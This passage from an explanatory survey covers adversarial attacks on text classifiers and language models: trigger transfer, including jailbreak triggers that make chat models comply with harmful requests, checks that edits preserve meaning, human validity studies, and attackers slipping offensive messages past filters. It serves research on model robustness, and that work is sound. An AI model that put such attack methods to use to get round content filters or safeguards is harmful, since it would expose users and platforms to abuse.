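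### Transfer from one model to another

A trigger is most useful to an attacker if it works on models other than the one used to find it. Song and colleagues' natural triggers for an LSTM lowered BERT's accuracy by 13.91 percentage points on positive SST reviews and 51.19 points on negative ones. Triggers found on SST also lowered the accuracy of a model trained on IMDB, by 28.85 and 18.13 points.

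Triggers seem to transfer better between classifiers that share word embeddings. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, Li, Liu and colleagues found triggers for a Yelp classifier that used FastText, a set of pre-trained word embeddings. On two other classifiers with FastText embeddings, these triggers were 80% and 42% as successful as triggers made for those classifiers. On three classifiers with GloVe embeddings, they were at most 20% as successful. On SST, however, triggers transferred easily between FastText and GloVe classifiers, so the choice of embeddings does not fully explain how well triggers transfer.

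Evidence on whether triggers transfer between language models is mixed. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reports that Wallace and colleagues' GPT-2 trigger also made OPT-350M, a model from a different developer, produce racist text without a new search. OPT-350M is close in size to the larger GPT-2 model on which the trigger had already worked.

*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) tested triggers meant to make chat models comply with harmful requests. The triggers transferred inconsistently between models, although earlier work had claimed that such triggers transferred to many. They transferred worst to Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, which had been trained with preference optimisation to favour the better-rated of several possible answers. Triggers found by searching on models of this kind did not transfer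 reliably to others either.

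## Automatic checks that the meaning is preserved

An edit can change a text's correct label, for example by adding "nobody" to an entailed sentence or swapping in a badly chosen synonym. People would notice many such edits, but an attack may try thousands of altered versions of one review, so automatic constraints have to do most of the checking. If these constraints work badly, a reported success rate means little, because it may count texts whose correct label has changed.

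Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) sorted constraints into four categories in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* and illustrated each with an edit to Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | What it requires | Edit that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "summer's" becomes "winter's" |
| Grammaticality | The edit adds no grammatical errors | "compare" becomes "compares" |
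| Overlap | Most of the characters stay the same | "summer's" becomes "5umm3r's", with stray characters added to "compare" |
| Non-suspicion | Readers take the text for unaltered writing | "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna" |

A line of Shakespeare reworded with "gonna" keeps its meaning, but Shakespeare never used the word, so a reader may suspect that someone has altered the line. What looks suspicious depends on the setting. A sentence that would seem normal in a young child's homework might stand out in an academic paper.

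Synonym attacks usually aim to satisfy all four constraints. Misspelling attacks give up grammaticality, and paraphrasing attacks give up overlap.

### How programs compute the checks

For single words, the usual check is the cosine similarity of their embeddings $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

For the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. An attack with a threshold of 0.9 would accept this swap. Some attacks limit the straight-line distance between the embeddings instead. If every embedding has length 1, the two rules are equivalent, because the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(u, v). A minimum similarity of 0.9 then corresponds to a maximum distance of about 0.45.

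A sentence encoder extends this to longer texts. TextFooler uses the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which, as *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021) explains, turns a text into 512 numbers. The attack then computes the cosine similarity between the numbers for the original text and those for the altered one. On the STS benchmark, for which people rated the similarity of pairs of sentences, USE's scores correlate with the human ratings at 0.782. A version of BERT with extra training on similarity reaches 0.865. BERTScore instead compares the individual tokens of the two texts, using embeddings that depend on context.

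Some attacks check fluency with a language model's perplexity, which is high when the model finds the words of a text unlikely:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\Big)$$

If the model gives each of four words a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. If a swap lowers one of those probabilities to 0.001 and leaves the others alone, the perplexity rises to about 32. In *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, Morris (2020) applied a similar rule to single words, rejecting any replacement with less than about a seventh of the original word's probability under GPT-2. Such a rule removes odd wording but can miss a change in meaning, because "a winter's day" is as fluent as "a summer's day".

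Grammar checkers look for errors directly. LanguageTool, a free checker, has thousands of handwritten rules and uses statistics to find unusual sequences of words.

Overlap is the easiest property to compute. The edit distance between "film" and "films" is 1, because they differ by one letter. *TextBugger* also reports the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of words that two texts share by the number of different words in both. Replacing "good" in "The movie was good" with either "decent" or "awful" gives a score of 0.6, because the two versions share three of their five different words. Since the score is the same for both replacements, *TextBugger* adds a sentence encoder.

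No standard formula measures non-suspicion, which is whether an altered text passes as real. A developer could train a classifier to tell altered texts from real ones, but Morris and colleagues used human judges.

### What similarity scores miss

Chiang and Lee (*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, 2022) tested whether a threshold on word similarity keeps good replacements and removes bad ones. They took words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News stories and looked up their synonyms in WordNet. They counted a synonym as good only if it matched the word's sense in the story. For instance, in "I highly recommend it", "commend" fits, but "urge" belongs to another sense of "recommend".

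The table shows how well similarity in counter-fitted embeddings separated good synonyms from each kind of bad replacement. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance in this test.

| Bad replacement | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.980 |
| Random common word | 0.900 |
| Synonym of another sense | 0.627 |
| Another form of the same word | 0.433 |

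Counter-fitting moves antonyms apart, so the first result is unsurprising. The last result is a bigger problem for tightening the check, because "recommends" tends to be closer to "recommend" than a real synonym is. A higher threshold therefore removes good synonyms and keeps ungrammatical forms of the original word.

These errors remain in finished attacks. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 word replacements made by PWWS, which takes its candidates from WordNet. They found that 75.4% matched the wrong sense of the original word and 20.2% matched the right one. These percentages are approximate because software identified the sense of each original word and can make mistakes.

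Sentence encoders were no better at catching these swaps. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in each story and measured the USE similarity. Antonyms lowered it about as much as synonyms did. Even when the replacements were random common words, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or higher, while attacks often set the threshold at about 0.85 or lower. The scores for good and bad replacements overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. Chiang and Lee point out that most encoders are not trained to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words.

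In an example from Morris, the premise is "Two bearded men sit side by side", and an edit changes the second sentence from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". USE gives the two versions a similarity of 0.93. The entailment model correctly switches its answer to "contradiction", but an attack that relied on USE would count this as an error by the model.

Text length makes the scores harder to interpret. One swapped word barely changes the embedding of a long review, so TextFooler compares only a window of 15 words around each swap. *Is BERT Really Robust?* reports that removing the sentence check from TextFooler lowered the average similarity of its examples from 0.65 to 0.58 on MR but only from 0.45 to 0.44 on SNLI. The paper attributes the smaller drop to SNLI's short sentences, because USE responds less to changes in meaning when sentences have fewer than about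 20 tokens. TextAttack's version of TextFooler skips the sentence check for texts shorter than the window.

Even a perfect measure of meaning would not rule out every invalid adversarial example, because an acceptable substitute can still change the correct label, as replacing "kid" with "girl" did in entailment. If the task is to distinguish Modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

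### Errors by the checking model

In most synonym attacks, an example counts as a success if the classifier $F$ changes its prediction and a similarity model $S$ gives a score above some threshold $\epsilon$:

$$F(x) \neq F(x_{\text{adv}}) \quad \text{and} \quad S(x, x_{\text{adv}}) \geq \epsilon$$

Morris points out that either the classifier or the similarity model $S$ could be wrong. If the meaning has changed and $S$ still gives a high score, the classifier's new answer may be correct. He calls a text that fools $S$ a second-order adversarial example.

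To measure how easily this happens, he ran two attacks at many similarity thresholds. One replaced words with synonyms to fool a classifier. The other replaced three words with antonyms and succeeded if the similarity stayed above the threshold. For example, in a film review it changed "please" to "displease", "love" to "hate" and "young" to "old", and USE still gave a similarity of 0.92.

Morris then plotted the success rate of the synonym attack against the success rate of the antonym attack as he loosened the similarity threshold. His score for a similarity model is the area under this curve divided by the product of the two highest success rates. If the area is 0.105 and the highest rates are 0.7 and 0.3, the score is 0.105/0.21, or 0.5. A high score means a threshold can let the synonym attack succeed often while still blocking most antonym texts.

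Across nine combinations of classifier and dataset, USE scored between 0.383 and 0.730 and BERTScore between 0.290 and 0.590. USE scored higher in all nine, though by only 0.001 for BERT on MR. BERTScore did better in a separate test on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. Morris suggests that BERTScore may be better at detecting one or two changed words and USE at detecting more.

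At any threshold, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack. Morris takes this as a sign that most published adversarial examples may be real errors by the classifier. This is weak evidence, because the antonym attack needed three words with suitable antonyms, which many short sentences lack, and a synonym attack can change the meaning without using any antonyms.

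### Letting people set the thresholds

Morris and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate whether the changes made by two attacks preserved a text's original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The attacks were TextFooler, run against BERT on IMDB, Yelp and MR, and the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, run against an LSTM on IMDB. Morris and colleagues proposed an average of 4, or "agree", as the minimum for a valid example. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70.

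Some published examples help explain the low ratings. In one favourable review, TextFooler changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals", and BERT switched the review's label to negative, as many readers would have done.

The attacks also made the grammar worse. LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people seldom make. Across 3,115 examples, the number of plural words after "a" or "an" rose from 20 to 294. Judges shown a mixture of real MR reviews and reviews altered by TextFooler identified them correctly 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

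Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to choose stricter thresholds. They showed people pairs of words at different levels of similarity and settled on a minimum word similarity of 0.9. With that minimum, they generated examples at five sentence similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and chose 0.98, at which raters agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. This threshold applies to a BERT sentence encoder, not to USE, so it is not directly comparable with TextFooler's. They also used LanguageTool to reject any edit that added a grammatical error, and they left the search method unchanged.

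| Dataset | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, tightened | Success, original | Success, tightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not tested | not tested | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not tested | not tested | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The ratings rose to about 4, though Yelp's was slightly lower, and judges' accuracy at spotting altered MR reviews dropped to 58.8%. Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to existing synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar.

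That conclusion holds only for the few edits that the tightened attack could make. Chiang and Lee's results suggest that a threshold as strict as 0.9 also rejects many real synonyms. They found that the tightened attack often just changed the form of a word, as in the example that opens Morris and colleagues' paper, where "film" becomes "films". The 10.6% on MR is therefore a poor estimate of how often some valid synonym swap would fool BERT, as HotFlip's 2% on SST was for the model it attacked.

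### Which constraint did the work

Morris and colleagues removed one constraint at a time to see how much each had lowered the success rate.

| Constraint removed | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| Word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% |
| Sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% |
| Grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% |

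The word threshold mattered most on every dataset. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, slightly more than the original TextFooler, even though the sentence threshold of 0.98 still applied.

The grammar checker made a difference of less than two percentage points, perhaps partly because it misses many errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 AG News texts in which LanguageTool had found nothing wrong and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per text. Morris and colleagues list the tightened attack's rate of grammatical errors as zero, which means only that LanguageTool did not find any. They also note that MR's text is all lower case with the tokens already separated, which makes it harder for a grammar checker to parse.

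### Comparing searches under equal constraints

TextFooler succeeded more often than the genetic attack, which could have been because of its search method or its looser constraints. Morris and colleagues separated these two possible causes by running both searches against BERT on 1,000 MR reviews with each set of constraints.

| Constraints | Search | Success | Words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
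| TextFooler's | Greedy | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77.0 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,225.7 |
| Tightened | Greedy | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27.1 |
| Tightened | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,431.6 |

Genetic search succeeded more often than greedy search under both sets of constraints, but it needed over 40 times as many queries. TextFooler's earlier advantage therefore came from its looser constraints. Zang and colleagues had also found that genetic search beat greedy search when both used the same candidate words.

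Changing the search method changed the success rate by at most 3.9 percentage points, while changing the constraints changed it by more than 80. If a new attack beats an old one by a few points, a slightly lower similarity threshold could explain the whole gain.

Readers cannot always rely on the thresholds stated in a paper. *Is BERT Really Robust?*, which introduced TextFooler, gives a minimum word similarity of 0.7, but Morris and colleagues report 0.5. According to comments in TextAttack's code, an analysis of TextFooler's released program and some test results also point to 0.5.

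The same comments describe a mistake in the sentence check. Angular similarity is 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between two embeddings in radians, but TextFooler's program left out the division by π. With the correct formula, a threshold of 0.5 would accept angles of up to 90 degrees. The program accepted only angles of up to 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), which corresponds to a cosine similarity of at least 0.88. The sentence check was therefore much stricter than a threshold of 0.5 suggests, although the word check was looser than the paper says. TextAttack's version also allows nouns to replace verbs and vice versa, although the TextFooler paper describes a filter that requires the same part of speech.

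### Attackers who do not need natural text

Strict constraints make sense only if a real attacker would have to obey them. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that much research on defences assumes restrictions that no realistic attacker faces. They describe five levels of restriction, from strictest to loosest:

- The attacker starts with a given input and may make only changes that people cannot detect.
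- The attacker starts with a given input and may change it visibly, as long as the content survives.
- The attacker may submit any input that looks genuine.
- The attacker may submit any input that contains certain content.
- The attacker may submit anything.

Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match is at the second level. The stream has to get past a program that looks for copyrighted video, but the viewers want it to succeed and will put up with cropping or an added border. Morris and colleagues' equivalent for text is someone who distributes an illegal copy of a PDF. The readers know the document has been altered and do not mind as long as the meaning is intact. According to a passage quoted in Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review*, Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling example of an attack that required undetectable changes.

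Awkward grammar alone is therefore not a reason to dismiss an attack, because a spam message can read oddly and still sell something. This argument excuses text that is ungrammatical or looks suspicious, but not text whose meaning has changed, since the PDF's readers still need its content. Excusing bad grammar also recovers little of TextFooler's lost success. Removing the grammar checker from the tightened attack raised its success rate on MR by only one percentage point. Most of the loss came from the word threshold, which was meant to protect the meaning.

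Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers who claim their work improves security to describe at least one realistic attacker who fits their rules. For a text attack, that description would show which of the four constraints to enforce.

### Better encoders and language models as judges

Some researchers have tried to build encoders that respond more strongly to changes in meaning. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) attributes the poor handling of antonyms by USE and BERTScore to their mostly unsupervised training, and proposes a replacement called the Semantics-Preserving Encoder. Chiang and Lee recommend DiffCSE, which can detect small differences between sentences, and advise researchers to test any checking model on the strange sentences that attacks produce.

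Automatic measures of whether meaning is preserved have remained unreliable. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) reports that they agreed poorly with human judgement in InCrediblAE, a shared task on adversarial examples. In the paper's own evaluation, two linguists instead compared altered texts and chose the one that better preserved the meaning.

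Recent papers often use a large language model as the judge. *LBA*, which introduced an attack that works with few queries in 2026, uses GPT-4o to assess examples made to fool BERT. GPT-4o correctly labelled 91.5% of the original MR reviews. Its score for whether altered reviews had kept their meaning ranged from 60.61% to 66.20% across five attacks. The LBA attack scored highest, but its lead of 0.09 points over the next attack is too small to show that it preserves meaning better.

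Comparisons with people give some idea of how far to trust such judges. For *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two people and a language model judged whether the altered text in 150 examples meant the same as the original. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.680 and 0.639 between the model and each person, and 0.634 between the two people. The model therefore agreed with each person about as much as they agreed with each other, but the two people often disagreed about whether the meaning had changed.

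*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested two language-model judges on a related task. Crowdworkers had edited reviews to change the opinion of the food or service, and other people had checked whether each edit worked. On 529 pairs of original and edited reviews, the judges rejected 84% of the failed edits but also half of the successful ones. Some of those rejections were for poor fluency or other changes in meaning that the human labels did not cover. According to the human labels, 94% of the edits the judges accepted were successful, compared with 83% of all edits.

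A judge with this error rate may be good enough to check a sample of finished examples but not to use inside a search. Suppose it wrongly accepts 16% of invalid texts, and an attack submits ten invalid versions of the same review. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 83%. Gilmer and colleagues relate adversarial examples to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. The same applies to a language-model judge if an attack keeps editing a text until the judge accepts it.

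## Asking people whether the examples are valid

A search that tries thousands of altered texts has to check them automatically, but people can check the few hundred that fool the classifier. Their answers depend heavily on the question. One estimate is that about 4% of TextFooler's successes are valid and another is 93%, mostly because the researchers asked people different questions.

### Running the survey

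A researcher can run the check as follows:

1. Draw a random sample from the altered texts that fooled the model, leaving out failed attempts.
2. Mix in unaltered texts and don't tell the raters which are which. No rater should label both versions of a text, because someone who remembers the first may repeat the same answer for the second.
3. Ask for the label first ("Is this review positive or negative?"), then ask about grammar and whether the text looks altered.
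4. Only then show the original beside the altered text and ask whether the meaning has survived. A rater who has read the original already knows what the altered text is supposed to say.
5. Give each text to several raters and decide in advance how to combine their answers.
6. Report how often the raters agreed with each other and how often they mislabelled the unaltered texts.

Including failed attempts in the sample that people rate makes an attack seem to preserve the original label more often than it does. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), the genetic attack fooled a model on 38.2% of film reviews. Raters confirmed the original sentiment of 86% of the reviews that fooled the model and 98% of those that did not. In a sample of everything the attack produced, they would therefore have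 confirmed the sentiment of about 93% (0.382 × 86% + 0.618 × 98%).

Unless people also label the unaltered texts, a researcher cannot tell an invalid example from one that was always hard to label. HotFlip's human readers mislabelled about one in seven altered news stories, but they mislabelled unaltered stories at almost the same rate. The rule for combining answers also affects the results. People did much worse on Jia and Liang's distractors when a mistake on any version of a question counted as a failure.

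Raw agreement between raters can also mislead. Cohen's kappa corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two raters give the same label to 85 of 100 reviews. If each calls half of the reviews positive, chance would produce 50% agreement, so kappa is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. If each calls 90% of them positive, chance would produce 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% agreement, so kappa is 0.03/0.18 = 0.17.

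### TextFooler's own test

*Is BERT Really Robust?* reports a favourable result from a small test of 200 adversarial examples, 100 made from MR reviews to fool an LSTM and 100 made from SNLI pairs to fool BERT. Two native English speakers completed each task. They rated the grammar and assigned labels for a shuffled mix of original and altered texts, then judged how similar the two versions of each text were.

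| Measure | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar of originals (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar of altered texts (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 4.27 |
| Same label for both versions | 92% | 85% |
| Similarity (0 to 1) | 0.91 | 0.86 |

With 100 examples, the margin of sampling error is about plus or minus five percentage points for the 92% figure and seven for the 85% figure.

The 92% is the share of pairs in which people gave both versions the same label, whether or not that label matched the dataset's. A pair therefore counted as a match even if a judge misread both versions in the same way. Both versions were in the mixture, so a judge might also have recognised a sentence and repeated an earlier answer. Some of the mismatches, though, may reflect careless judging rather than texts damaged by the attack. The paper reports neither the judges' accuracy on the originals nor their agreement with each other,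 so readers cannot tell how many mismatches each cause produced.

The similarity question was lenient. Judges chose between "similar", "ambiguous" and "dissimilar", which counted as 1, 0.5 and 0. A score of 0.91 could mean that out of 100 pairs, 91 were similar and 9 dissimilar, or that 82 were similar and 18 ambiguous. Two sentences can also be similar without meaning the same thing. When Morris and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether TextFooler's changes to MR reviews preserved the meaning, the average answer was 3.37 on a scale from 1 to 5, or 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those reviews were changed to fool BERT instead of an LSTM. Fooling BERT takes slightly more edits, but the difference seems too small to explain the gap.

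### Judging one replacement at a time

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) suspected that people don't look closely when asked to compare two long texts that differ by a few words. So they showed raters individual word replacements, taken from attacks on BERT that used AG News stories and Yelp reviews.

For each of four attacks, Hauser and colleagues collected 100 word pairs without context and another 100 shown in an 11-word fragment with the change highlighted. Ten crowdworkers rated each word pair from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) on whether the replacement preserved the meaning. In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. The researchers then added an explanation and included pairs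 with obvious answers, such as "sofa" and "couch", to catch careless raters.

A replacement counted as acceptable if its average rating was above 5, or "somewhat agree".

| Attack | Acceptable without context | Acceptable in context | Average rating in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 22% | 24% | 3.47 |
| PWWS | 21% | 13% | 2.70 |
| BERT-Attack | 4% | 7% | 2.55 |
| BAE | 0% | 3% | 1.85 |

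Context lowered PWWS's score, which fits Chiang and Lee's finding that most of its replacements match the wrong sense of the original word. BAE did worst even though it had the strictest sentence-similarity threshold of the four.

Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often every replacement in a text would be acceptable. If $p$ is the share of acceptable replacements and $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words, then

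$$P(\text{all acceptable}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, p^i$$

A TextFooler text with one replaced word has a 24% chance of passing, one with two has a 5.8% chance, and one with three has a 1.4% chance. Weighting these by how many words the attack usually changed gave an overall chance of about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE.

The formula assumes that replacements are independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimates generous, because people are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes even if each is fine alone. But acceptable replacements may cluster in certain texts, which would raise the share of examples that pass. In the extreme case, where either all of a text's replacements are acceptable or none are, 24% of TextFooler's examples would pass.

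More importantly, this test doesn't measure whether the original label still applies. Replacing "pizza" with "pasta" in a favourable restaurant review would probably fail the test because it changes the meaning, but the review would still be favourable. The 4% is a good reason to doubt that TextFooler produces paraphrases, but it is much weaker evidence about how often BERT gets the sentiment wrong.

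TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version instead of the original. When Hauser and colleagues corrected this without changing the thresholds, TextFooler's success rate fell from 84.99% to 24.95% on AG News and from 90.47% to 49.22% on Yelp.

### A survey of nine attacks

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked people about labels as well as meaning. They ran nine word-level attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using film reviews from IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes and business reviews from Yelp. From the 25,283 successful examples, they selected about 3,000 of at most 50 words. They recruited 378 adults, 178 through advertisements and the rest through the crowdsourcing service Prolific.

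Each participant read five altered and five unaltered texts in random order, never two versions of the same one. For each text, they gave the sentiment, judged its grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer, they marked the words they thought it had changed. They then saw four more altered texts, first with only the number of changed words and then beside the originals.

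| Texts | Labelled correctly | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | not applicable |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
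| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |

FGA is a faster version of Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack, IGA is another genetic attack, and Kuleshov is a greedy attack. People's accuracy in labeling examples from the first four attacks in the table did not differ significantly from their accuracy on the originals. On examples from BAE and CLARE, they did little better than guessing. BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack take their replacements from a masked language model, while TextFooler and FGA use counter-fitted embeddings. BAE's examples were more natural than TextFooler's, in that they raised less suspicion, but they were much less likely to be valid.

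Overall, participants gave the correct label to 71.86% of the altered texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put the other 28.14% in a different class, but some of these are probably ordinary mistakes, since people also mislabelled 11.22% of the originals. If they made mistakes at the same rate on altered texts, the share $c$ whose sentiment really changed would satisfy

$$0.2814 = c\,(1 - 0.1122) + (1 - c) \times 0.1122$$

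which gives $c$ = 0.22. The attacks then reversed the sentiment of about 22% of the texts.

Participants suspected 60.33% of the altered texts. They had read in the questionnaire's introduction that a program may have replaced some words, so they were looking for changes, which readers of a review site usually don't do. If there were equal numbers of altered and original texts, participants would tell them apart with about 69% accuracy, almost the same as Morris and colleagues measured for TextFooler. Participants who suspected a text found 45.28% of its changed words. When participants were told how many words had changed, they found 52.38%.

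Participants suspected altered texts more often when they found the meaning unclear. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they called "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they called "very clear", which is close to the rate for originals.

The grammar results are harder to interpret. When participants saw the altered texts beside the originals, they said that 40.6% had new grammatical errors, with rates ranging from 16.4% for CLARE to 55.4% for BERT-Attack. But when they saw only the altered texts, they reportedly found the most errors in CLARE's and the fewest in BERT-Attack's. They also reportedly found fewer errors in texts with more changed words, while the grammar checker LanguageTool detected more. Participants were reportedly less suspicious of texts with errors, too. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that perceived errors do not make a text seem less natural.

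A simpler explanation is that they read some answers the wrong way round. The question about single texts was "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" means that the text has no errors. If the published figures count "yes" as a report of errors, correcting this removes all three oddities, and the results then show that grammatical errors do raise suspicion. The side-by-side question asked directly about new errors, so this problem does not affect its 40.6% figure.

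Changing more words made texts more suspicious, less clear and less faithful to the original, but Dyrmishi and colleagues found no linear relation with validity. This makes sense for sentiment, because one badly chosen word can do more to change the sentiment of a short review than ten harmless ones. Their sample contained many heavily altered texts. Of the 1,656 ratings listed by size of change for the first part, 452 were for texts in the highest group, with close to 40% of their words changed. TextFooler, by comparison, changed an average of 16.7% of the words to fool BERT on MR. The suspicion figures may therefore be too high for a typical attack, though the validity figures are less affected.

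The choice of participants affected grammar judgments more than labels. Native speakers reported new errors in 45.0% of altered texts, compared with 31.7% for people with limited English, but the two groups gave the correct label at similar rates, 70.7% and 72.4% respectively.

### Examples written by people

Low validity might be due to clumsy programs, in which case people should be able to do better. Mozes and colleagues had 43 crowdworkers attack RoBERTa on 170 IMDB reviews by replacing individual words. The workers had to preserve the meaning and grammar. After each attempt, they saw how the model's prediction had changed, and coloured highlighting showed which words most affected the prediction. A separate group then rated the sentiment of the altered reviews, and another group rated how natural they were.

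The "Valid successes" column below is the success rate multiplied by the share of successful examples that kept their sentiment. It is approximate because Mozes and colleagues left out texts whose average sentiment rating was exactly neutral.

| Edited by | Success rate | Sentiment kept | Valid successes | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 11 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |
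| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| Particle swarm | 100.0% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 |

People were worse than the programs at preserving sentiment, possibly because the highlighting drew them to the words that expressed the reviewer's opinion. The rules made the task much harder, since workers had fooled the model 86% of the time when they did not have to preserve meaning or grammar. Among successful examples that kept their sentiment, those written by people were not significantly more or less natural than those from any program.

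People needed very few queries, though the count leaves out those used for the highlighting. But they were slow, taking an average of 111 minutes over four reviews.

By this measure, TextFooler fooled RoBERTa with a valid example on about 92% of the reviews, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such models are robust. In a review that called a film "one of the dullest movies", TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", and the model switched its label to "positive". Raters still gave the altered review the most negative rating possible, presumably because the rest of it was hostile. Hauser and colleagues' raters would almost certainly have rejected the replacement, also correctly, because "neatest" does not mean "dullest".

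BAE kept the sentiment of 82% of its successes here, but Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants gave its examples the correct label only 55.4% of the time. The difference is probably due to length. IMDB reviews average a couple of hundred words, and BAE changed only about 4% of the words in its valid successes, while Dyrmishi and colleagues' texts had at most 50 words. A few odd words may change the label of a short text more easily than that of a long review.

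### Correcting the success rate

In the earlier example, a model classified 900 of 1,000 texts correctly until an attack flipped 720 of them, for a success rate of 80% and an after-attack accuracy of 18%. Suppose raters decide that only 25% of those 720 texts keep their original label. Then only 180 are valid adversarial examples, and the valid success rate is 180/900, or 20%. If only these count as successful attacks, the model's after-attack accuracy is (900 − 180)/1,000, or 72%.

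| | All flips | Valid flips only |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that fooled the model | 720 | 180 |
| Success rate | 80% | 20% |
| Accuracy under attack | 18% | 72% |

Raters usually see only a sample. If they accept 25 of 100 randomly chosen flips, the true share of valid flips probably lies between 17% and 34%. That would put the valid success rate between 13% and 27%, and accuracy between 66% and 78%.

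The 72% is also a best case for the model. The attack stopped on each text as soon as it changed the prediction, so it never searched further for a valid example for the other 540 texts. A search with better constraints might find one for some of them.

A language model could rate all 720 texts cheaply, but the two judges tested on restaurant reviews in the previous section wrongly rejected half of the successful edits and accepted 16% of the failed ones. At those error rates, a judge would accept 90 of the 180 valid texts and about 86 of the 540 invalid ones. The total of 176 would be close to the true count of 180, but nearly half of the accepted texts would be invalid.

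A researcher can still use such a judge to estimate the overall rate by having people check a sample first. If the judge accepts a share $s$ of valid texts and $f$ of invalid ones, and accepts a share $a$ of all texts, the valid share is

$$v = \frac{a - f}{s - f}$$

Here the correction gives (0.245 − 0.16)/(0.50 − 0.16), or 25%. It works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new texts as on the sample. It also doesn't identify which texts are valid, so it can't be used to select clean examples for a benchmark or training.

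### When the reader may notice the edit

Some researchers reject the requirement that altered texts look natural. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue that security research should start from what real attackers want and test attacks on security tasks, for which they collected datasets. The attackers they describe want to get offensive messages past a filter, see only whether a message passes, and can't make thousands of queries. Their attack succeeds if the message passes and the reader understands the insult, even if the spelling is odd.

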